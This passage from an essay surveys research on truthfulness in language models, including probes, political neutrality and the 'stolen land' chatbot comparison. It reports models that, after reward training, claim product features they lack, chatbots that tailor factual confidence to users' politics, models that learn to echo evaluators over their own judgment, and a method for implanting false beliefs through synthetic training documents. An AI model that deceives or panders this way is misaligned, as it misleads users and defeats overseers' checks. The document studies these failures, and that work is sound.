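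This answer shows why the word suits ChatGPT better than a rock, but it leaves "indifferent" ambiguous. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading depends on it, and that is all its owner needs. The argument that ChatGPT has no concern for truth shows at most that it doesn't care. Whether its answers depend on the facts is a separate question that experiments can answer.

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines bullshitting without referring to whether the model cares about the truth. On her definition, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that language models can do this but "need not", given appropriate guardrails, so it depends on how a particular system is made. Applying her definition requires a way to tell a real assessment from an imitation.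 A chatbot's statement that it has verified a claim is weak evidence that it did. A tester would learn more by inserting known falsehoods into the chatbot's drafts and counting how many it removes.

### Training a shopping assistant to please

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how far a model's claims depended on the facts available to it, and what happened when training rewarded something else. The researchers used an imaginary online shop with an AI assistant. The customer could see the prices of three products, but only the assistant could see their features. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature in one version, showed that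 the product lacked the feature in another, and left the matter open in the third. A second language model then classified what the assistant told the customer.

Researchers tested two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
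|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers used Cramér's V to summarise the full results, including the assistant's negative and uncertain claims. This statistic is 0 when the claims are unrelated to the information and 1 when the information completely determines them. It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The published percentages for the older Llama 2 7B give a similar fall, from about 0.43 to 0.21. Both models still claimed the feature more often when the product had it, so neither became entirely indifferent.

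The models might have lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them. To find out, Liang and colleagues asked each model about the feature separately, as a multiple-choice question, and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its internal belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between this belief and what the model claims. A model that always says what it believes scores near 0, and so does one that always says the opposite, so the sign of *r* is needed to tell honesty from lying. After training, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

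That conclusion is plausible, but the index is a rough measure. It treats a multiple-choice response as the model's belief, but that response is itself an answer, and the next section considers whether it reveals a belief. The index also tends to rise when a model says yes to nearly everything, because its claims then vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. In a separate test, the researchers report an index of 0.987 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they used only cases with a known drawback, such as a risky investment fund, so there was little reason for the model's beliefs to vary either. They acknowledge that scores so close to the maximum may hide differences.

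The shop results are firmer because they don't depend on measuring beliefs. They also show a difference that the term "soft bullshit" leaves out. Hicks and his co-authors' argument implies that Llama produced soft bullshit both before and after the training, because neither version cared about the truth. But a customer who asked for an OLED screen would have been much better off with the version from before the training.

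The researchers changed the model's factual claims about televisions by changing what the training rewarded, which shows directly that developers can influence what a model says without holding a mistaken view themselves. The effect also extended to a set of political questions, where the newly trained Llama 3 used vague phrases such as "many experts say" about 10 points more often, and true but misleading statements about 4 points more often. These figures are less reliable than those from the shopping test, because human raters often disagreed about which answers fit these labels. A phrase such as "it could be argued" may also be fair when the question is about values.

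Liang and colleagues also asked several models to reason in writing before they answered. The answers contained more empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths. Many of the prompts cast the model as a salesperson, so it could use the extra reasoning to find a better pitch. The result isn't evidence against training that uses a test to check the outcome of the reasoning. The shop experiment also doesn't show how commercial chatbots behave, since their developers combine many kinds of reward and can tell raters to check facts.

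### Answers that follow the user

*AI Pandering (2026)*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an audit of two commercial chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers had language models play users with various political outlooks and discuss immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. The simulated users never stated their ideology, so the chatbots could only infer it from the users' messages.

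The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views and appeared early in the conversation. Sometimes a chatbot encouraged the user to act on those views.

Some of these findings are more troubling than others. A chatbot that acknowledges a user's concerns will seem to move towards his views, as a polite person would. Recommending a conservative magazine to a conservative may be no worse than recommending a Thai restaurant to somebody who likes Thai food. But the safety of a vaccine doesn't depend on who asks about it. If the confidence of the answer changes with the user's politics while the evidence stays the same, the model is fitting its answer to the user.

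A chatbot that shifts its answers toward what each user would like to be true can still be accurate on average. Suppose the evidence supports a claim with probability 0.7, and the chatbot gives a probability of 0.9 to users who would like the claim to be true and 0.5 to those who wouldn't. If the two groups are the same size, its average answer is exactly 0.7, but every user gets an answer that is off by 0.2. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for each answer is 0.04 higher than for an answer of 0.7. Testing the chatbot on each question once, in neutral words, would not reveal the problem. It might also show no political leaning in a chatbot that tells conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear.

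The audit can't show why the chatbots do this. Raters may have preferred agreement, or a developer may have rewarded engagement. Pretraining could contribute too, because people often reply to a political post by agreeing with it, and a base model learns to predict such replies. Simulated users may also express their politics more consistently than real ones. To partly address this, the researchers looked in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, for the same tendency to adopt a user's framing.

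### Correction without aims

Reynolds calls this kind of agreement a clear case of accurately tracking the wrong target. He proposes examining the "arrangement" that produced an answer rather than the model's attitudes. The arrangement is the model together with any prompts, documents, tools, checkers and human reviewers that can affect the answer at the time. He calls an answer "answerable" to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can change what the arrangement produces, accepts or later withdraws. He offers this diagnosis in place of the charge of bullshit, and the remedy it implies is a way for the facts to affect the answer rather than a better attitude in the model.

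Some of this answerability comes from the training text. What people have written about the boiling point of water reflects many measurements and corrections, and a model that learns from it benefits from them without measuring anything. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Training on text doesn't guarantee it, because propaganda also leaves lasting patterns in text. A model trained on text that was revised to please an audience or follow a party line inherits the effects of those revisions instead, and it can become fluent in that text without becoming more accurate.

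After training, a new fact can affect an answer only through what Reynolds calls a live route, such as a search, a calculation or a correction from the user. A user's correction may improve the rest of the conversation, but nobody else benefits unless the product stores it.

A live route doesn't guarantee that errors get fixed. Reynolds says an arrangement needs five features for that to happen. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much territory Russia gained in Ukraine last month, and its draft answer is out of date.

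1. Target access. Information about last month's fighting has to reach the chatbot, so the search must return a recent report.
2. Detectability. The system must register that the draft and the report disagree.
3. Independence. The report must not repeat the draft's error, as it might if both came from the same mistaken article.
4. Attribution. The disagreement must be specific enough to show what needs changing.
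5. Effective uptake. The system must then change the answer for the better, before the user relies on it.

Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer whose monitor correctly signals that the readings have drifted. If everyone ignores the alerts, the first four features are present but the readings stay wrong. A correction mechanism can also work well but serve a purpose other than accuracy, as with the filter that blocked Alice's correct answer about Bucha, which changed the output in time but made it worse.

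When the concern is a developer's influence, the most important property of a checker is its independence from the chatbot it checks. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 true-or-false questions and gets 100 wrong. Two checkers would each get 100 wrong as well, but one shares 80 of the chatbot's errors and the other shares only ten. If the chatbot looks up the answer whenever the checker disagrees, and the lookups are reliable, it ends up with 80 errors using the first checker and ten using the second. The more independent checker requires more work because it triggers 180 lookups instead of 40. A developer that trains both the chatbot and its checker on the same data may give them the same mistakes. Reynolds cautions that a shared origin doesn't prove this, and that testers have to measure how often the errors coincide.

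Hicks and his co-authors doubted that search engines and databases would solve the problem, because a model writes its queries by predicting text, as it writes everything else. They cited tests from 2023 in which connecting GPT-4 to mathematical software improved its answers only moderately. A model can write the wrong query or misread the result. But if the query is right, a calculator's answer doesn't depend on how or why the model wrote the query.

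Reynolds predicts that each addition to a model will help only with certain tasks.

| Addition | Where it should help | Where it should not help much |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from people | Conversational fit, and facts that the raters can check | Facts for which raters have no evidence |
| Retrieved documents | Recent or well-documented facts | Questions that need a new measurement or experiment |
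| Running code | Programs and calculations, especially if the model revises after an error | Cases where the data are stale or the tests miss the point |
| Images | Recognising objects | Precise measurement |
| Comparing several of the model's own answers | Inconsistent reasoning | Facts that none of the answers draws on |

He describes a medical experiment that would test his distinction between routes. Some questions would be about what published guidelines recommend, and others would depend on a patient's current measurements. If he is right, retrieval should help mainly with the guideline questions and a measuring tool mainly with the measurement questions. If retrieval alone helped about equally with both, that would count against the distinction.

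Success in this experiment would be weak support, as Reynolds recognises, because anyone would expect a system to do better when it has the information a question requires. He therefore proposes a harder test, in which researchers would classify the routes in advance and use his five features to predict results for new combinations of tools and tasks. If a simpler model, based only on what relevant information reached the system, predicted the results equally well, he could no longer claim that his scheme is useful. He has published designs for such tests and tried the analysis on simulated data, which he says cannot establish that claim. The scheme is a good way to find missing checks, but its predictions about real systems have not yet been tested.

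### Which requirements need an aim

A system that cares about nothing could still meet most of the requirements for truth-seeking set out earlier. It could state few falsehoods, report its confidence accurately, change its answers when good evidence changes and avoid its developer's errors. These requirements concern how its answers relate to the facts, the evidence or the developer. To avoid asserting what it treats as false, a system needs something that works like a belief, but it could meet this requirement too without trying to find anything out.

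Reynolds's five features describe how a system can correct an error once the relevant evidence arrives, but inquiry into an open question also requires deciding which evidence to look for. A research agent may have time for only 20 of thousands of possible searches. To inquire well, it has to choose searches that could show its draft is wrong over those that would only add another supporting citation, and try another approach when one fails. Such an agent has an aim, at least in the modest sense that the prospect of a correct answer guides what it does next, which doesn't require consciousness or a love of truth.

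A tester could check whether a model aims at the truth by making the truth harder to find than an answer the user will like. An agent might get a question on which the user plainly favours one answer, many articles that support that answer, and a long technical report that refutes it. Its instructions would say that the user will rate its answer and that nobody will check it. If the agent regularly reads the report and gives the unwelcome answer, across many subjects and for users with opposing views, then "aims at the truth" describes its behaviour better than "aims to please".

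## What it means for a model to treat a claim as true

To test a model's honesty, testers need to know what it treats as true, which can mean at least three things. A model *asserts* the claim that cakes normally bake at 350 degrees Fahrenheit if it gives that temperature when a user asks. It *marks* the claim as true if the numbers it computes while reading the claim resemble those it computes for other true claims. It *relies on* the claim if it sets the cake programme to 350 when a user asks for code to run a smart oven without specifying a temperature.

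A model can do one of these without the others. If a system prompt instructs a chatbot to say 450, it may tell customers 450 and still write 350 into the oven's code. The multiple-choice answers that "Machine Bullshit" counted as a model's beliefs were also assertions, so they don't establish what the model held true. Changing only what a model asserts leaves evidence elsewhere in its behaviour, but a developer who changes all three may leave none.

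### Whether models have beliefs

A simple argument that models have beliefs is that chatbots seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something also believes it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers this too quick, because a model may carry information without knowing anything. A walker can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing about animals.

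They assume, for the sake of argument, that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask what would make such a state a belief. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. A person who falsely believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while a person who only imagines it has not.

Pretraining selects internal states for how well they help predict text. If most recipe websites gave 450 degrees by mistake, a state that represented 450 would help predict those websites, so it would serve its function despite being false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a base model probably has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of how kitchens work. Fine-tuning can change this. If raters reward answers for being true, training selects internal states for how they contribute to true answers, and a state that represents 450 no longer serves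 its function. A camera that connects the model to the world might have the same effect, as might training text that a developer chose for its accuracy, but text that merely happens to be accurate would not be enough.

They acknowledge, but don't resolve, the problem that raters reward what they believe to be true, so fine-tuning may give a model the raters' opinion as its standard. The argument also has a second problem, which is that it depends on the developer's purpose. Two models could have identical weights, one because its developer selected accurate text and the other because its developer was lucky. By this argument, only the first would have beliefs, though both would behave identically in every test.

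Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. The tester asks whether the claim is the case, adds up the probabilities of every reply that agrees, does the same for every reply that disagrees, and calculates

strength of belief = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree)).

Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.60 to "yes", "sure" and similar answers, 0.15 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.25 to replies that avoid the question. Its strength of belief is 0.60 / 0.75, or 0.80. A tester learns more from this figure than from a single sampled answer, but it still measures only how ready the model is to assert the claim. A system prompt instructing the model to say 450 could push the figure for 350 close to zero.

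Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't spend its winnings. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number in a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. For the claim about cakes, they come to this:

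- Accuracy. The representation marks 350 as true, and gets most other settled facts right that the model had every chance to learn.
- Coherence. It marks "cakes don't normally bake at 350" as false, gives the same verdict when the tester rewords the claim, and copes with combinations such as "cakes bake at 350 and Paris is in France".
- Uniformity. The same method of reading it also works for cities, numbers and medicines.
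- Use. The model draws on it when it writes. If researchers alter the representation so that 350 counts as false, the recipes should get worse.

These conditions don't refer to anyone's purpose, so a base model could meet them, and a tester can check each one separately. But testing accuracy requires claims whose truth nobody seriously disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein rule out test items such as whether humans have free will or whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, although they would like to know what models think about them. Among the remaining claims, truth nearly always coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners. A method that detected only acceptance would therefore look like a truth detector until it was tested on a claim that most people get wrong.

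### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers usually read such a representation with a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

1. The researchers collect statements whose truth they know. Their simplest set has 1,594 sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true.
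2. They feed each sentence to the model and record the activations at the final full stop, where information from the whole sentence can come together. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers, the successive stages of the computation.
3. They choose a layer and subtract the average activations from each sentence's own, which leaves a list of numbers *h*. Using 1,116 of the sentences, they then find the weights *w* that best separate true from false in the formula P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)). The product *w*·*h* means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.
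4. They score the 478 sentences they held back. The measure, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that has everything backwards gives 0.
5. They apply the same probe, without retraining it, to other kinds of statement.

Researchers call the direction of the weights *w* a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the score. With different labels, the same procedure produces a probe for partisanship, discussed in a later section.

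A probe with 4,096 adjustable weights might find a pattern in any set of numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing Llama's weights with random ones. Probes trained on statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights, so the pattern comes from the model's training.

### What probes miss

High scores in step 4 have often dropped in step 5. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on sentences without the word "not". They reported that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences. They blamed the probing technique, which had detected something other than truth.

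Bao and colleagues instead suspect that probes fail because of weaknesses in the models. They trained four types of probe on plain statements from six topics in each of eight Llama models, then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements. For the two weakest models, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics for the mid-range models, on five for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and on all six for its fine-tuned version. For the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference. The trend supports Bao and colleagues' explanation, but they set a low bar by counting any score above 0.5 as a success.

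Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on which layer of the model one tests. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements scored nearly perfectly on other plain statements but close to 0 on negated ones, getting almost all of them wrong. A probe that had learned only whether a city and a country belong together would produce these scores, because it would label the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both forms well. Bao and colleagues tested this model at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two patterns about equally strong, so a later layer might have given them a better result.

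Some evidence also supports uniformity. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on average for statements about cities. But Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement about cities made the truth direction almost unrelated to the original one at many layers. Probes also did badly when a statement required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list grew to five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore held information about which longer statements were true, but in a form that the first probe could not detect.

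Most probes also label every statement either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so a model can't have learned whether they are true. Conventional probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added rule that let them abstain.

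The researchers built a probe that examines every token, instead of only the last, and has separate outputs for true, false and neither. It worked better and carried over better to new subjects. They also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are nearly independent rather than opposite, scoring 1.93 on a scale where 1 means a single axis and 2 means two fully independent ones. A model can therefore lack the signal for "true" without having the signal for "false".

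Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the models used these signals by shifting the activations along the "true" direction just before the word that determines whether the statement is true, such as the name of the country. The standardised difference between the effect on the correct word and the effect on a random one was 0.44 for their probe and 0.16 for a common simpler one. Another older probe reached 0.41 although it generalised poorly, so a direction can affect a model's output without being a general representation of truth.

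The meaning of the third signal is less clear. All the "neither" statements contained invented names, so the probe may partly detect unfamiliar words. A disputed claim about who provoked a war contains only familiar words, and nobody has shown that a model would mark it as "neither", or that it should. The probes in these studies give useful evidence about what small and mid-sized models treat as true on simple facts, but they can't yet reliably detect lies in political answers.

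### What rewards for correct answers cannot guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee that a model will be honest. "Latent" knowledge means knowledge about things that the people asking the questions can't observe. Developers who use these methods may therefore still need to examine a model's internals to learn what it treats as true.

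Friedl and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model to classify computer programs as correct or incorrect, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 programs without making a mistake. A model that reports its own best judgment can get a perfect score, but so can a model that predicts the engineer's labels, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. The feedback therefore doesn't favour either model. The two behave differently only on programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which they encounter only after training.

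The theorem makes this precise. It assumes that

- the reward depends on the evaluator's best guess about the right answer;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances;
- the training method is indifferent between models that do equally well in training, so that it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The framework also simplifies honesty by assuming that every question is about the value of some variable, that an honest answer is the value the model considers most probable, and that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables.

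The theorem shows only that this may happen and gives no probability. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, which could favour honesty or work against it. The theorem also does not cover methods that use a model's internal states as well as its behaviour, so better probes could avoid the problem.

A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model becomes an evaluation simulator. This theorem makes stronger assumptions, including that the model chooses the best possible answers however circumstances change, and that its answers affect only its reward. No existing model is that capable, but the theorem shows which behavior the incentive favors. If a developer's raters consistently marked 450 degrees as correct, a good enough model would learn to output 450 while its internal model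 of the world still contained 350. Ratings can thus change what a model asserts without changing what it marks as true or relies on.

### Implanting false facts

The false baking temperature comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025), which tested whether developers can change all three. The researchers trained models to believe 24 falsehoods, including that cakes bake at 450 degrees. They built on a method from Wang et al. (2025), who had examined whether such falsehoods survive scrutiny and how a model represents them. Slocum and colleagues added tests of whether the model uses the falsehoods elsewhere.

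For each falsehood, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. A language model then wrote varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and criticised and revised each one. The researchers mixed 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and further trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The web pages, and a tag at the start of each invented document, kept the model from bringing up oven temperatures in unrelated conversations.

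They compared this with two alternatives. One was the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude wrote to make the falsehood convincing. The other was a technique that edits the model's weights directly, one short claim at a time.

The researchers used three kinds of test to measure how deeply a model held a belief. To test how far the belief spread, they asked the model for things such as code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether the belief lasted, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had Claude argue against the belief over four turns. Finally, they applied probes to the model. Another model judged most of the answers, and the researchers left out those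 it found ambiguous.

Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Both the system prompt and training on the documents led the model to use the falsehood in related tasks, but the prompted model often abandoned it when challenged. This was partly to be expected, because some of the challenges gave the model a new instruction that conflicted with the old one. The document-trained model usually kept to the falsehood, even in debate, where it often defended it with details from the invented background. More thinking time didn't lead it to reject the falsehood either. In a separate test, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B recalled that 350 was common advice and still settled on 450.

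Standard truth probes classified most of the falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, both after prompting and after training on documents. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even if the model will abandon it when someone objects.

The researchers then tried a stricter probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims, trained the probe to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, and always tested it on a subject left out of its training. The table shows the results for each kind of falsehood after document training.

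| What the falsehood contradicts | Example | Under challenge (70B model) | Stricter probe (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model has read, because the event came later | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all |
| Reports of a recent event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed 3 of 5 |
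| Technical knowledge | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Detected |
| Basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Weakest, and some gave way | Detected |

The results for the latest events are less impressive than they look, because the untrained model already found many of those falsehoods plausible. Even when the probe detects a falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly responded to the frequent expressions of surprise in the invented documents.

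Training did not make models consistently treat a falsehood as true when it conflicted with basic knowledge. The model trained on the false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is probably because much else in the model's training depends on the real law of gravity, while very little depends on one golfer's career.

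A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get the same depth without retraining a model for each fact. The researchers trained a model to accept whatever facts appeared in a tagged block of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still gave in to persistent objections more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

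A developer can therefore do more than tell a model what to say. It can use a system prompt to change the model's answers and the work it does for users, though a user who argues may get the original view back. It can also use documents to change what the model asserts, marks as true and relies on, provided the claim is plausible. Developers can therefore at least partly achieve what Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion", in which a developer makes a system sincerely repeat a falsehood. The claims that were easiest to implant and hardest to detect concerned recent events, including an international political event.

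These experiments show what a developer could do, not that any company has done it. They implanted separate facts, usually one at a time. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the method could implant a connected political outlook or a set of values. Such an outlook would affect much more of what a model has already learned.

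## Accuracy, balance and neutrality on contested questions

If a developer trains a model to say that cakes bake at 450 degrees, anyone with an oven can show that the claim is wrong. It is harder to say what would make an answer wrong when the question is whether a country should admit more immigrants, because that depends both on facts, such as what immigration does to wages, and on values, such as how much the interests of newcomers should count.

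Evidence may not settle the factual part either. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 research teams submitted results from the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams ran an average of 17.5 statistical models each, varied in how they adjusted for differences between countries and years, and reached conflicting conclusions. A truth-seeking model should report that conflict, presenting more than one view because the evidence is divided and not merely because two parties disagree.

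### Four standards

People who ask for a fair answer to a political question may have any of four standards in mind:

- Accuracy. What the answer states is true, and its confidence matches the evidence.
- Equal space. Each side's case gets about the same room.
- Equal treatment of mirrored requests. Two requests that differ only in which side they favour get equally good responses. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" test, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses, compares pairs of this kind.
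- Refusal to take sides. The answer doesn't say which side is right, whether it describes both or says nothing.

The table applies each standard to a factual question and to one that depends on values.

| Standard | Is human activity the main cause of recent global warming? | Should the state execute murderers? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Yes", with high confidence | Correct facts about deterrence, cost and wrongful convictions, which don't settle the question |
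| Equal space | Half the answer goes to a view that the evidence contradicts | Both cases get the same room |
| Mirrored requests | A user who wants an essay denying human causes gets as good an essay as one who wants the opposite | Essays for and against are equally good |
| Refusal to take sides | The model withholds a well-established fact | The model leaves the verdict to the user |

A model that simply answers "yes" about warming is accurate, but it takes a side and gives the other side no space. If its developer retrained it to give both views equal space, users would wrongly think that scientists are evenly split. On the death penalty, a model can meet all four standards by describing the cases for and against correctly and at similar length. A model that says it favours abolition can still meet two of them if its facts are right and it writes equally good essays for either side. Passing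 a test with mirrored requests therefore doesn't show that a model keeps its opinions to itself.

Training can improve a model on one standard and make it worse on another. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) asked models whether claims in social media posts were true, and varied only the details of the person posting. After training with one openly published recipe, two models became better at telling true claims from false ones, but they also shifted, by less than one percentage point, towards doubting claims from posters with lower-status jobs, such as line cook. None of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more.

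### Why complete neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political views over others, and argue that no system can fully achieve it. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. The midpoint between left and right is not neutral either, because moderate views are also political, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They also argue that people with opinions write and select the training data, and that because a model's output is partly random, it could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer to a particular user.

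These arguments show that no answer is neutral in every sense, but a model may still be able to meet one stated standard. For example, a tester can check whether a chatbot gives equally useful instructions for registering to vote in a liberal state and a conservative one. The argument about silence also depends on what silence is compared with, because a chatbot that won't recommend a candidate leaves the front-runner's lead in place but didn't create it.

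Fisher and colleagues think partial neutrality is worth pursuing and propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related information without answering, set out all reasonable views, or take a position and label it as biased. Across many conversations, a system can treat all users and topics uniformly, adapt to each user's own bias, or come with a published account of its leanings. The eighth way is a market where users can choose among systems with different biases.

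Some of these are incompatible. A system can't both treat users uniformly and adapt to their politics. Adapting also conflicts with truth-seeking when the question is factual. ChatGPT and Grok did this when they expressed different confidence in the same facts to users with different views. Setting out all reasonable views still requires somebody to decide which views are reasonable.

That decision affected the researchers' own test of four models from 2024 and 2025. They chose in advance which kind of answer each question deserved, and acknowledged that these choices were subjective. For questions from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 68.8 per cent of these questions and avoided another 16.7 per cent. The researchers counted these responses as excessive caution, but someone who thinks the declaration's list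 of rights is open to debate would have considered it fair to present several views. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o, one of the four models tested, labelled the answers, and a human check of a small sample found 75 per cent agreement with its labels.

### "Is America on stolen land?"

In February 2026, Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, posted screenshots of four chatbots answering this question. According to Fox News, ChatGPT's "short answer" was "yes", Claude ultimately said "yes", Gemini called the matter "complex" and Grok said "No", but Newsmax reports that all the chatbots except Grok treated the question as complicated or contested. Musk praised Grok as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate", though if Fox News is right, ChatGPT was nearly as direct. Screenshots that a company's owner selected can't show how often each chatbot gives the same answer. The screenshots also illustrate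 how a one-word reply can leave unclear which question it answers, because "stolen" raises at least three questions.

Some contested questions are historical, such as how European powers, and later the United States, acquired the land of Native nations. They used war, forced removal, treaties and purchase, and the mixture varied from place to place. In one well-documented case, the United States recognised the Black Hills of South Dakota as Sioux land in an 1868 treaty, but Congress took them in 1877 after prospectors found gold there. Elsewhere Native nations sold land, sometimes willingly and often under threat. Historians can investigate each case, and a chatbot would be wrong to say that settlers bought all the land or none of it.

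Whether these acquisitions were legally theft depends on whose law applies. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court held that Native nations had a right to occupy their land, but that the government could end this right by purchase or conquest. Under that rule, most of the takings were not theft in American law. But the judges came from the country that gained the land, and the Native nations had their own rules about who could use the land. American law did not excuse every taking either. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the Sioux compensation for the Black Hills, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

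People who agree on all of this can still disagree on the moral question. Some think that taking a people's home by force is theft, whatever the courts of the time said. Others reply that most nations got their territory by conquest, so calling it theft singles out one country for what nearly all did. People also disagree about whether a wrong done in 1877 makes today's ownership wrongful, now that millions of people who took no part in it have built their lives there.

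Grok's "No" might therefore be a denial that force was used, a statement about American law or a moral judgment. Only the denial would be plainly false. ChatGPT's "yes" is ambiguous in the same way, and "complex" is true but useless unless the rest of the answer explains why. A better short answer would be that the United States took much of its land by force or by breaking treaties, that its own law permitted most of this, and that people disagree about whether to call it theft and what that would imply today. It takes no side on the moral question, but it doesn't give equal space to false claims about the history.

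Testers could learn more by asking about other conquests, such as the Norman conquest of England or Turkey's capture of northern Cyprus in 1974. A model that calls one country stolen but not another should be able to give a relevant difference, such as a broken treaty or the time that has passed. If its answers instead depended on which political side usually makes the accusation, that would be evidence of a political leaning.

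### Whether truths about values fit together

That test assumes that moral judgments should be consistent with one another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that consistency can help a model much less with questions of value than with questions of fact. He starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that true things are all connected while lies are "kind of disconnected". If so, a model trained on incomplete and partly false text could use the connections to infer what is missing and find the errors.

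Queloz calls a set of truths systematic if they don't contradict one another and some of them can be inferred from others. He uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A three-by-three grid contains exactly one cross, which is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. It follows that the cross is not in the right-hand column, even if nobody has written that down. A detective uses the same property against witnesses who have agreed on a false story, because the story eventually conflicts with something she can verify.

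Truths about values may lack this property. Queloz draws on value pluralism, a tradition associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, which makes four claims:

1. There are several distinct values, such as liberty, equality, honesty and kindness, and they don't reduce to a single one.
2. They can conflict by their nature, and not only because time or money is short.
3. No common unit or fixed order of priority says how much of one value is worth how much of another.
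4. Truths about them therefore need not form a coherent whole.

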